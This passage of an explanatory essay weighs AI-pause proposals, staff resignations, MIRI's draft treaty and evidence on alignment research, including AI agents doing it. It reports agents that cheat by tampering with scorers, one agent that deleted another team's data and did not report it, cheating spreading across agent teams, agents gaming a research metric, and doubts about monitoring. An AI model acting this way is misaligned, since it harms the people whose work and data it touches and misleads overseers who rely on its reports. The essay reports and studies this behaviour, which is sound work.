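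The right choice depends on *c* only if the campaign helps one plan at the expense of the other. Alexander suggests that the campaign might not help Plan A at all, in which case it does harm at every value of *c* above zero. If it helped both plans, it would be worth supporting at every value of *c*.

Whether much of the remaining hope lies inside the leading companies also depends on *c*. If *c* is 30%, Plan C accounts for 28.5 of the 32.5 percentage points of survival probability without the campaign. If *c* is 1%, it accounts for less than a fifth of the total, and it would account for more than half only if the chance of a pause were below about 1.2%. Someone nearly certain that alignment will fail would therefore have to be almost as pessimistic about getting a pause before fallback work became her main hope.

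Thirty per cent may be too high. Careful companies have to be ahead, they have to use that lead for alignment work when the time comes, and the work has to succeed before the lead runs out. If the first two each have a 70% chance, the third needs a 61% chance for the total to reach 30%. For someone who thinks alignment would take fifty years at the present pace, research would have to go 100 times as fast to finish within a six-month lead, or 300 times as fast to finish within two months. Her estimate of Plan C therefore depends almost entirely on how much the AI systems of that time could speed up the work.

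Others support Alexander without sharing the pessimists' fears. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He wants careful companies to keep their lead because precautions such as closer monitoring are expensive, and a company with rivals close behind can't afford them.

### Pausing without giving up the lead

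Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable, and it moves the staff who did that research to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If no rival follows, it resumes training.

If a limited pause raised the chance of a global one by the same three points but reduced *c* by only a tenth of its value, it would be worth trying for anyone who puts *c* below about 20%, compared with 4.9% for the full campaign. Even if it raised the chance of a global pause by only one point, the threshold would be about 8%. Someone can therefore favour a limited pause without being close to certain that alignment will fail.

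Companies could instead promise to pause if the others do, but Irving doubts that this is easier to get. Each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals were likely to do, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join. But it would still have to decide when to conclude that nobody was following, and the evidence for that might also be ambiguous.

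In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) defends stopping more broadly. He starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that humanity's chances depend heavily on Plan C. He also accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. It doesn't follow that each person or group should, since some can work only on a pause while others work only on alignment.

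Mowshowitz also disputes the trade-off itself. He grants that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable forms to help it slightly, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. He is also unsure about *c*. He respects those who think alignment is "highly doomed" under Plan C but isn't fully convinced by them, and he allows that the problem might prove difficult but very doable. He adds that building superintelligence could end in disaster even if somebody solves alignment. That possibility lowers the value of Plan C even for people who are hopeful about the technical work.

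### Whether Plan C is just racing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the view of technologists who openly want America to win the AI race. He says the tone is different, but both plans rest on the same reasoning, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first.

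Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and Plan C does badly by that test. If three rival companies each believe they are the careful one, each will try to widen its lead, and none will have much time for alignment. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

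Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the careful companies, which he accepts might fail. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if it tries for a bargain and fails. He compared this to asking Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil, or asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on Twitter, which he hates, to avoid leaving it to bad people.

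Ben Pace, another LessWrong writer, quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and offers different comparisons. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens is arming too, to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In another comparison, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

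Alexander's comparisons all assume that the world would be tolerable if the better side won, while Pace's assume that the better side's project is itself a grave danger. If a careful company has a 30% chance of aligning its superintelligence and a careless one has a 10% chance, then having the careful company win raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and Alexander's comparisons seem apt. If the chances are 1% and 0.3%, Pace's comparison to a doomsday device is closer to the truth.

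The Mexican example also includes a government strong enough to arrest both groups. Plan C is meant for a world without such a government, where stopping the citizens might leave the country to the cartels.

### Whether safety staff should resign

By the time Alexander wrote, some staff had already left. The best-known resignation was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September. AFP (2026) reported that month that fears about AI had grown as workers at major companies resigned with warnings. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

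On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

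Like Alexander, Bengio doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He draws the opposite conclusion about what staff should do, partly because he thinks they have somewhere better to work. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He is therefore asking a pessimist to do technical research elsewhere, not to abandon it. How much she gains by moving depends on whether LawZero's approach can be ready before the companies build superintelligence.

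He also reports that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy such AI morally, as one would expect from Buterin's objection. According to Coxon, whom he quotes, the colleagues who stayed had accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". People who think this way may do useful alignment research, but Plan C also requires somebody to insist on stopping at the right moment.

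This makes the choice awkward for a near-certain pessimist who works at a leading company. By her own estimate, her technical work there adds little, so little would be lost if she left, and her warning may help win a pause. Yet she is among the colleagues most likely to object when the company decides whether to spend its lead, and if everyone like her leaves, the optimists will make that decision.

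Seth Herd and cousin_it debated how to divide effort between alignment and slowing AI down. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a summary on an AI-written satirical site, they concluded that ideally fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit loudly, along with a larger share of the staff who make models more capable. A few prominent departures can attract attention, but many more would add little publicity and leave fewer people doing alignment work.

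### What present alignment work achieves

If alignment staff stay, it matters how well their methods work. In early December the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating, or reward hacking, includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

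| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. This suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, and that it matters which developers lead, as Plan C assumes. Cheating is also more than an inconvenience. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in August, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

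But an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would still cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks. The rates also come from tests in which Gray Swan could recognise cheating, and the pessimist worries about plans too sophisticated for people to recognise.

Agents may also behave worse together than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the system had accepted the teammate's cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching cheats offered little protection. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with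 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A low rate for a single agent is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a large team, and companies would probably use large teams during the last months of Plan C.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the overall danger from the company's models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it had. The second claim relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the current models were trained, and direct tests of their alignment. The report describes two of these as making hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can together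 make a strong case, but a much weaker one if a single error could affect them all. The report's listed limitations include a possible error of this kind, that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, the evaluation group, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could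 tell.

The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

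Limited ability is the one safeguard that a superintelligence would certainly lack, so METR's agreement is only weak evidence for Plan C. It is also only weak evidence against it, because both MIRI's argument and the hopeful view predict that systems too weak to take over will mostly behave well. Suppose that models had a 90% chance of behaving as well as today's best if Plan C were going to work, and a 60% chance if it were going to fail. Seeing them behave that well should raise a 30% estimate of *c* to 39%, and a 1% estimate to only 1.5%. The two people holding these estimates would still disagree about what the companies should do.

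### How Herd and cousin_it would divide the effort

Herd and cousin_it debated by each writing a statement in private, then revising it in response to the other's until neither wanted to make further changes. cousin_it argued for activism to slow AI down. Barlark summarises the reasoning as being that companies move faster than society can respond, so some money should shift towards activism. He cites the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who helped make cars safer without ever working on car technology.

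Herd answered that the choice depends on the particular project and that general arguments can't settle it. The pair's post links to a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. This fits the example above, where changing one number reverses the answer.

The exchange also considers a worry close to Wei Dai's, that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. One could respond by leaving faults unfixed until the last minute, so that small failures frighten people into caution, but the exchange compares that to playing chicken with the headlights off. A pessimist who gives Plan C a 1% chance might still be tempted, since she has little to lose if the late repairs fail. She would first need a reason to think the failures would be bad enough to cause a pause but mild enough to survive. The Hugging Face break-in has not led to a pause so far.

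By the end, according to Barlark, they agreed that people should work urgently on both alignment and slowing down, and on better ways to choose between them. Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which he thinks people now judge largely by "vibes". The answer could raise or lower *c*. A pessimist at 1% might join Alexander in protecting the careful companies' lead if research showed that present methods work on superhuman systems, while evidence that they fail would give people who now say 30% a reason to support stopping.

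## Alignment research as the condition for ending a pause

Even most campaigners for a pause need alignment research, because they want the pause to end one day, but only once people can build superintelligence safely. Somebody has to work out how to do that, and others may have to judge whether the answer is right, so a pessimist who leaves research to campaign for a pause may only be postponing the research.

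### When a pause may end

Proposals for a pause differ in what must be true before it may end. The halt that MIRI adopted as its policy objective would last until humanity's "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena has drastically changed", and until people can keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described braking for "a very long time", until the world finds "some realistic path forward". Neither text specifies who would decide, or how. MIRI would think it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence, but warned that regulators might struggle to tell when building it had become safe.

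MIRI's governance researchers have since produced a much more detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and any research that brings superintelligence closer. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the world has:

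- an alignment research field with a record, over years, of solving alignment-related problems;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a development project that proceeds cautiously under global monitoring.

Nobody could meet the first two conditions without alignment research. But all four conditions are suggestions in the paper's main text, and the treaty's articles contain no exit condition. The treaty would last indefinitely unless amended by its Executive Council, which would at first be just the United States and China, and every member would have to agree to an amendment. The council would also hold a review conference every three years.

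The draft defines its restrictions far more exactly than the conditions for lifting them. It bans training new models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires monitoring of any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. That also makes it hard to write an exact test for when to lift the restrictions.

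The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

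The signatories do not all agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it just a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Both descriptions fit, because the prohibition would last until researchers solve alignment, which might take ten years or never happen.

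Pollsters could measure both scientific consensus and public buy-in. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. But the statement sets no threshold for either condition. A consensus might also form too early for a near-certain pessimist. She already disagrees with most AI researchers about the danger, so they could accept a method that she expects to kill everyone.

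Max Tegmark, the institute's president, divided people in AI safety into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who oppose racing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to him on LessWrong, proposes a different division. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, so that humanity can safely build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The reply deliberately leaves open whether Plan 1 includes a safety project as a way to end the pause.

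| Text | What must be true | Who judges | What anyone could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2024 objective | People understand AI far better and can secure it | Not specified | Nothing specific |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Suggested: a record of success, a consensus on methods, controls on misuse, a cautious project | The United States and China, each with a veto | The length of the record, though the draft sets no minimum |
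| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public accepts it | Not specified | Opinion among scientists and the public, with no threshold |
| Plan 1 | People can safely build an aligned superintelligence | Not specified | Nothing specific |

### Whether MIRI's treaty has an exit plan

Critics of MIRI's draft treaty complain that it has no exit plan. Many of them prefer a controlled takeoff, in which an international body lets developers build more capable AI in steps. Before each step, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the step is safe. These critics think the treaty would slow practical alignment work by keeping stronger models from researchers. They also think governments might abandon a long halt before the work was finished.

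Defenders of the treaty reply that its council could also approve development once somebody presents a credible safety case. They argue that people will know much more by then, so any standard written today would be a guess. On this view, the two plans might well end the same way and differ mainly in how long the pause lasts.

That is a reasonable defence of leaving out a precise test. But a procedure for changing the rules is useful only if the people running it can tell a sound safety case from an unsound one, and MIRI doubts that many people can. If 10% of proposed solutions are sound, and a judge accepts 70% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, only 28% of the solutions she accepts will be sound. If two such judges decide independently and both must agree, the figure rises to 58%, but they will reject about half of the sound solutions.

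A double veto helps, but 58% is far too low for a decision that could kill everyone. To reach 99%, each government could accept only about 2% of unsound solutions. If both governments rely on the same experts, the second veto adds little. So alignment research has to produce both solutions and better ways of checking them.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes another obstacle in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Within one country, companies can show their secret methods to a neutral regulator that builds no AI itself and approves or rejects the next step. The United States and China have no such regulator between them. If American developers had to explain their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would expect the methods to leak. Disclosing methods as evidence for ending the pause might therefore help secret projects break it.

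### What researchers could do in the meantime

The draft treaty restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A new Coalition Technical Body would draw the boundaries, subject to a veto by either government. For alignment researchers, the main rules would be roughly these:

| Work | Position under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Theory of agents and goals | Free, unless it would advance AI capabilities |
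| Running and studying existing models | Free, but larger chip clusters must be in monitored facilities |
| Training or retraining with up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only listed techniques |
| Retraining an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exemptions for safety evaluations |
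| Better methods of training general AI | Restricted if they would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train |

The free allowance is small, about what 16 H100s can compute in a week. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone could still use the allowance to make a small misaligned model and test methods for detecting the misalignment.

Researchers running experiments above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new way of training models to be honest would first have to be listed. Its safety purpose would not exempt it if it also made models much more capable. The Technical Body might have hesitated over RLHF, which began as a step towards supervising AI but also made models far easier to sell. Nobody could publish or teach a method that the Technical Body had prohibited.

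### Whether frozen models are enough

Some people think a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the feedback they most need, and Belrose (2023) opposed a pause partly for this reason in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Researchers make progress by repeatedly evaluating a model's behaviour, choosing a correction and applying it. Belrose objected that a pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align "pretty well". She expected the field to enter a "winter" in which false but plausible speculation became orthodoxy because nobody had the evidence to refute it. She thought this had happened before, with examples including the comparison with evolution and the distinction between inner and outer alignment.

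A critic in the comments on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* doubted that larger models were needed and replied that the argument would count against any slowdown, even an effective one. Belrose did oppose even an effective global pause, but mainly because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much.

Progress in the three years since then gives her argument some support. Researchers could hardly have used GPT-4 to learn how large teams of capable agents pick up cheating from one another, as Vaid did with this year's models. But the same progress weakens the argument against pausing now. Development would stop at much stronger models, whose behaviour researchers are far from understanding. They could probably study those models for years and keep learning new things.

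Delaying a pause until better models exist has its own danger. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is much harder.

A near-certain pessimist thinks that good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence about systems that could take over. The draft treaty suggests ending a pause after a record of success over years, but researchers would have to build that record on the frozen models the treaty allows. By her own argument, the record would be poor evidence about a superintelligence.

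She could accept ending the pause in small steps, with the methods that worked on each model tested on a slightly stronger one. Carlsmith recommends something like this. He thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause that ends when somebody has solved alignment, and would prefer continued restraint at every level of capability, with a standard to meet before moving to the next. MIRI would answer that aligning the first system able to take over would still be a first attempt. The alternative is to end the pause only when a theory explains why methods that work on weak systems will also work on strong ones. A pause would interrupt research on such a theory least, because that research has the least need for new models.

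### What each year of waiting costs

A pause also means more deaths if safe superintelligence would save lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith adds a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he thinks another year of pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects research to achieve that easily for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

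The requirement is less strict for a pessimist, because someone who dies during the pause loses only a small chance of being saved. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence built now would be safe, *g* the amount that another year of research adds to *p*, and *m* the yearly chance of dying in the meantime. If life after safe superintelligence would be so long that a year beforehand hardly counts, another year of pause is worthwhile when

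*g* > *m* × *p*

With *m* at 0.75%, another year of the halt is worthwhile if it raises *p* by more than 0.0075 percentage points when *p* is 1%, or 0.6 points when *p* is 80%. The hypothetical researcher expects a fifty-year halt to raise *p* from 1% to 80%, which is about 1.6 points a year if progress is steady. That is more than the required gain in every year, so she should want the whole fifty years.

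This rule is also an exit condition, but it could end a pause at a different time from the conditions in the treaty and the statement. If research stalled with *p* at 90%, the rule would end the pause, whereas a demand for consensus might prolong it indefinitely. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety. He also doubts that advocates are right to call a pause worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast research is reducing that risk.

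If nobody does any research, *g* is zero, and the rule has the odd result that the pause should end at once even if *p* is only 1%. A near-certain pessimist would surely reject that, because she thinks the years people live during the pause are most of the time they have left. For her, a pause is worth having even without alignment research, but then she has no reason ever to end it.

### Fifty years of research in a ten-year pause

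Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years is much more feasible than one of several decades. If governments manage a ten-year pause, and alignment needs fifty years of research at the present pace, as assumed earlier, research has to go five times as fast. If researchers also have to show that their methods have worked for five years before the pause can end, they need the solution by the fifth year, so research has to go ten times as fast. Hiring more people might not be enough, because Soares suspects that some of the work comes in pieces that take 25 years however many people join in.

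Estimates of how long alignment will take vary widely. *We're Not Ready*, which favours a global pause in principle, doubts that anyone can put a timeline on the breakthroughs and says that even decades might not be enough. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy thought that ten years or less could be enough, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them sharing the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether, the supposed medium of light, before Einstein found a theory that didn't need it. If alignment research is also missing the right idea, a solution could come sooner or later than the present pace suggests.

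Funders' choices before the pause also matter, because training researchers takes time. Suppose training takes three years and the ten-year pause begins two years from now. The table shows how fast the enlarged field would have to work, compared with today's, to finish before the pause ends.

| What funders do | Speed needed once the new researchers are ready |
|---|---|
| Train more researchers now | 5.2 times |
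| Support the present field, and expand it when the pause begins | 6.4 times |
| Stop all research now, and rebuild the field when the pause begins | 7.1 times |

In the first row, the present field does three years' worth of work while the newcomers train, and the larger field then has nine years to do the remaining 47 years' worth. In the last row, nobody does useful work for five years, and the new field then has seven years to do all 50 years' worth. Rebuilding would probably take longer than three years because few experienced people would be left to teach the newcomers.

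If the pause lasted fifty years instead of ten, the timing would hardly matter. The present pace would be enough in the first two cases, and the rebuilt field would have to work only about 6% faster than today's.

### Banning superintelligence for good

Someone who wants a permanent ban, as Yampolskiy does, needs no condition for ending it and so seems to need no alignment research. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks people won't really have that choice, because any actual ban will be too imperfect to last.

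He worries most about improvements in algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of a leading developer's computing power would catch up with a frozen frontier in about four and a half years. A ban would probably slow this progress, and the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms to slow it further, but a few people working on algorithms are much harder to detect than a data centre.

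A supporter of a permanent ban might therefore want alignment research as insurance. Suppose the ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and somebody builds a superintelligence as soon as it does. Over fifty years, the chance of a breakdown is about 39%. If people have a 1% chance of surviving a breakdown, their overall chance of survival is 61%. If alignment research raises that 1% to 21%, the overall chance rises to 69%.

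Alignment research could also make a pause more likely to break down, by revealing better training methods or by leading a government to think that it could now build superintelligence safely. If it raised the yearly chance of a breakdown to 1.5%, overall survival would fall to 58%, lower than with no research. The benefit of the research and the added risk cancel out at a yearly chance of about 1.4%. A supporter of a ban thus has reason to fund research that is unlikely to help anyone build AI and to oppose the rest.

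A permanent ban also needs permanent enforcement. Carlsmith shares some of Belrose's fear that the necessary institutions could concentrate power dangerously. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong defense of a pause that gives people time to build better institutions, but a weaker defense of a permanent ban, because the enforcers would never give up their powers.

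### Leaving the problem to smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the pause to make people smarter and leave alignment to them. This is the most direct way to support a temporary pause without funding alignment research now. Regulators may also find progress easier to judge under this approach, which is partly why Soares has suggested brain emulation.

Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to need a pause of more than a decade. He adds that the enhanced people might eventually have to study real AI systems, and somebody would again have to decide when it was safe to proceed. Enhancement therefore postpones the need to meet a condition for ending the pause but doesn't remove it. However, enhanced people might be much better at judging whether that condition had been met. If they accepted 2% of unsound solutions and today's experts accepted 20%, that difference alone could justify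 the wait.

### Whether to pay for the research now

A pessimist who wants a temporary pause must accept that somebody, whether ordinary or enhanced people, has to do alignment research before the pause ends. She can reasonably campaign while others do that research. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* similarly argues that the two plans are not opposed. Its author, a self-described alignment pessimist, is moving from alignment research to Plan 1, but still says in the comments that technical progress now would mean "needing less time after the ban".

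How much a pessimist should spend on alignment research before a pause depends on how long she thinks alignment will take. If she is certain that it needs fifty years, she can succeed only if the pause is very long, and a late start would then matter little, so she can leave most of the spending until the pause begins. If she thinks fifteen or twenty years might be enough, she has a much stronger reason to fund research now, because a ten-year pause might be only just long enough, and using three of those years to train researchers could make it too short.

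Even the first of these pessimists has reason to keep a small alignment field alive. It would retain people who can teach the next generation, and they could start working out how to tell a sound safety case from an unsound one. Governments will need to know how to do this before they can end a pause of any length, and knowing it earlier might improve the treaty they sign at the start. Carlsmith notes that technical work can also help make the case for restraint. MIRI's current policy of campaigning for a halt while supporting a little alignment research is therefore consistent, as long as someone is ready to expand the research when the halt begins.

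## Whether AI systems could do the research themselves

The estimate that alignment needs fifty years assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it a hundred times as fast, they would need six months, and they could do the field's next ten years of human work in about five weeks. Human work would then matter mainly as preparation. A month's delay at that stage would allow as much research as eight years of delay today.

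The same systems would also speed up the rest of AI research. The hypothetical researcher who gives alignment a 1% chance expects superintelligence in about three years. If both kinds of research became a hundred times faster, superintelligence would be eleven days away and alignment six months away, so alignment would still come far too late. But the pause she needs would shrink from 47 years to less than six months, which governments or companies might manage. Plan C, in which careful companies use a short lead to work on alignment, depends on a speed-up of this kind.

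Forecasters disagree about when such help will arrive. In the conversation Patel published in late November, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, human researchers have many more years when their own progress matters.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence and separately consider the challenges that arise early. Alignment is the clearest case of an early challenge, because an aligned superintelligence can't exist until someone has solved it. Any AI systems that did the work would have to be weaker ones that people may not fully trust.

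### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not reflect ability alone.

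In a survey in the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by roughly 1.7. That is far less than 100, although answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence and the agents are improving quickly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the acceleration to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

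AI has gone much further in mathematics. OpenAI has published results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in November the company released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected *n*². On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

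AI can settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, yet it fails at more than half of the half-day tasks that OpenAI's researchers give it. One likely reason is that a proof checker gives fast and reliable feedback, while many research tasks have no such check. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because companies announce the theorems their models prove and seldom count the ones the models fail to prove.

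### Experiments on automated alignment research

Some alignment problems also come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly. The agents have to train a stronger model from those labels, and they succeed if it performs as well as it would have with correct ones:

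gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For example, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model.

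In a later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small model, and a separate program scored the results. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

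Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of cheap trial and error than of who has better ideas. It is still useful, because an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

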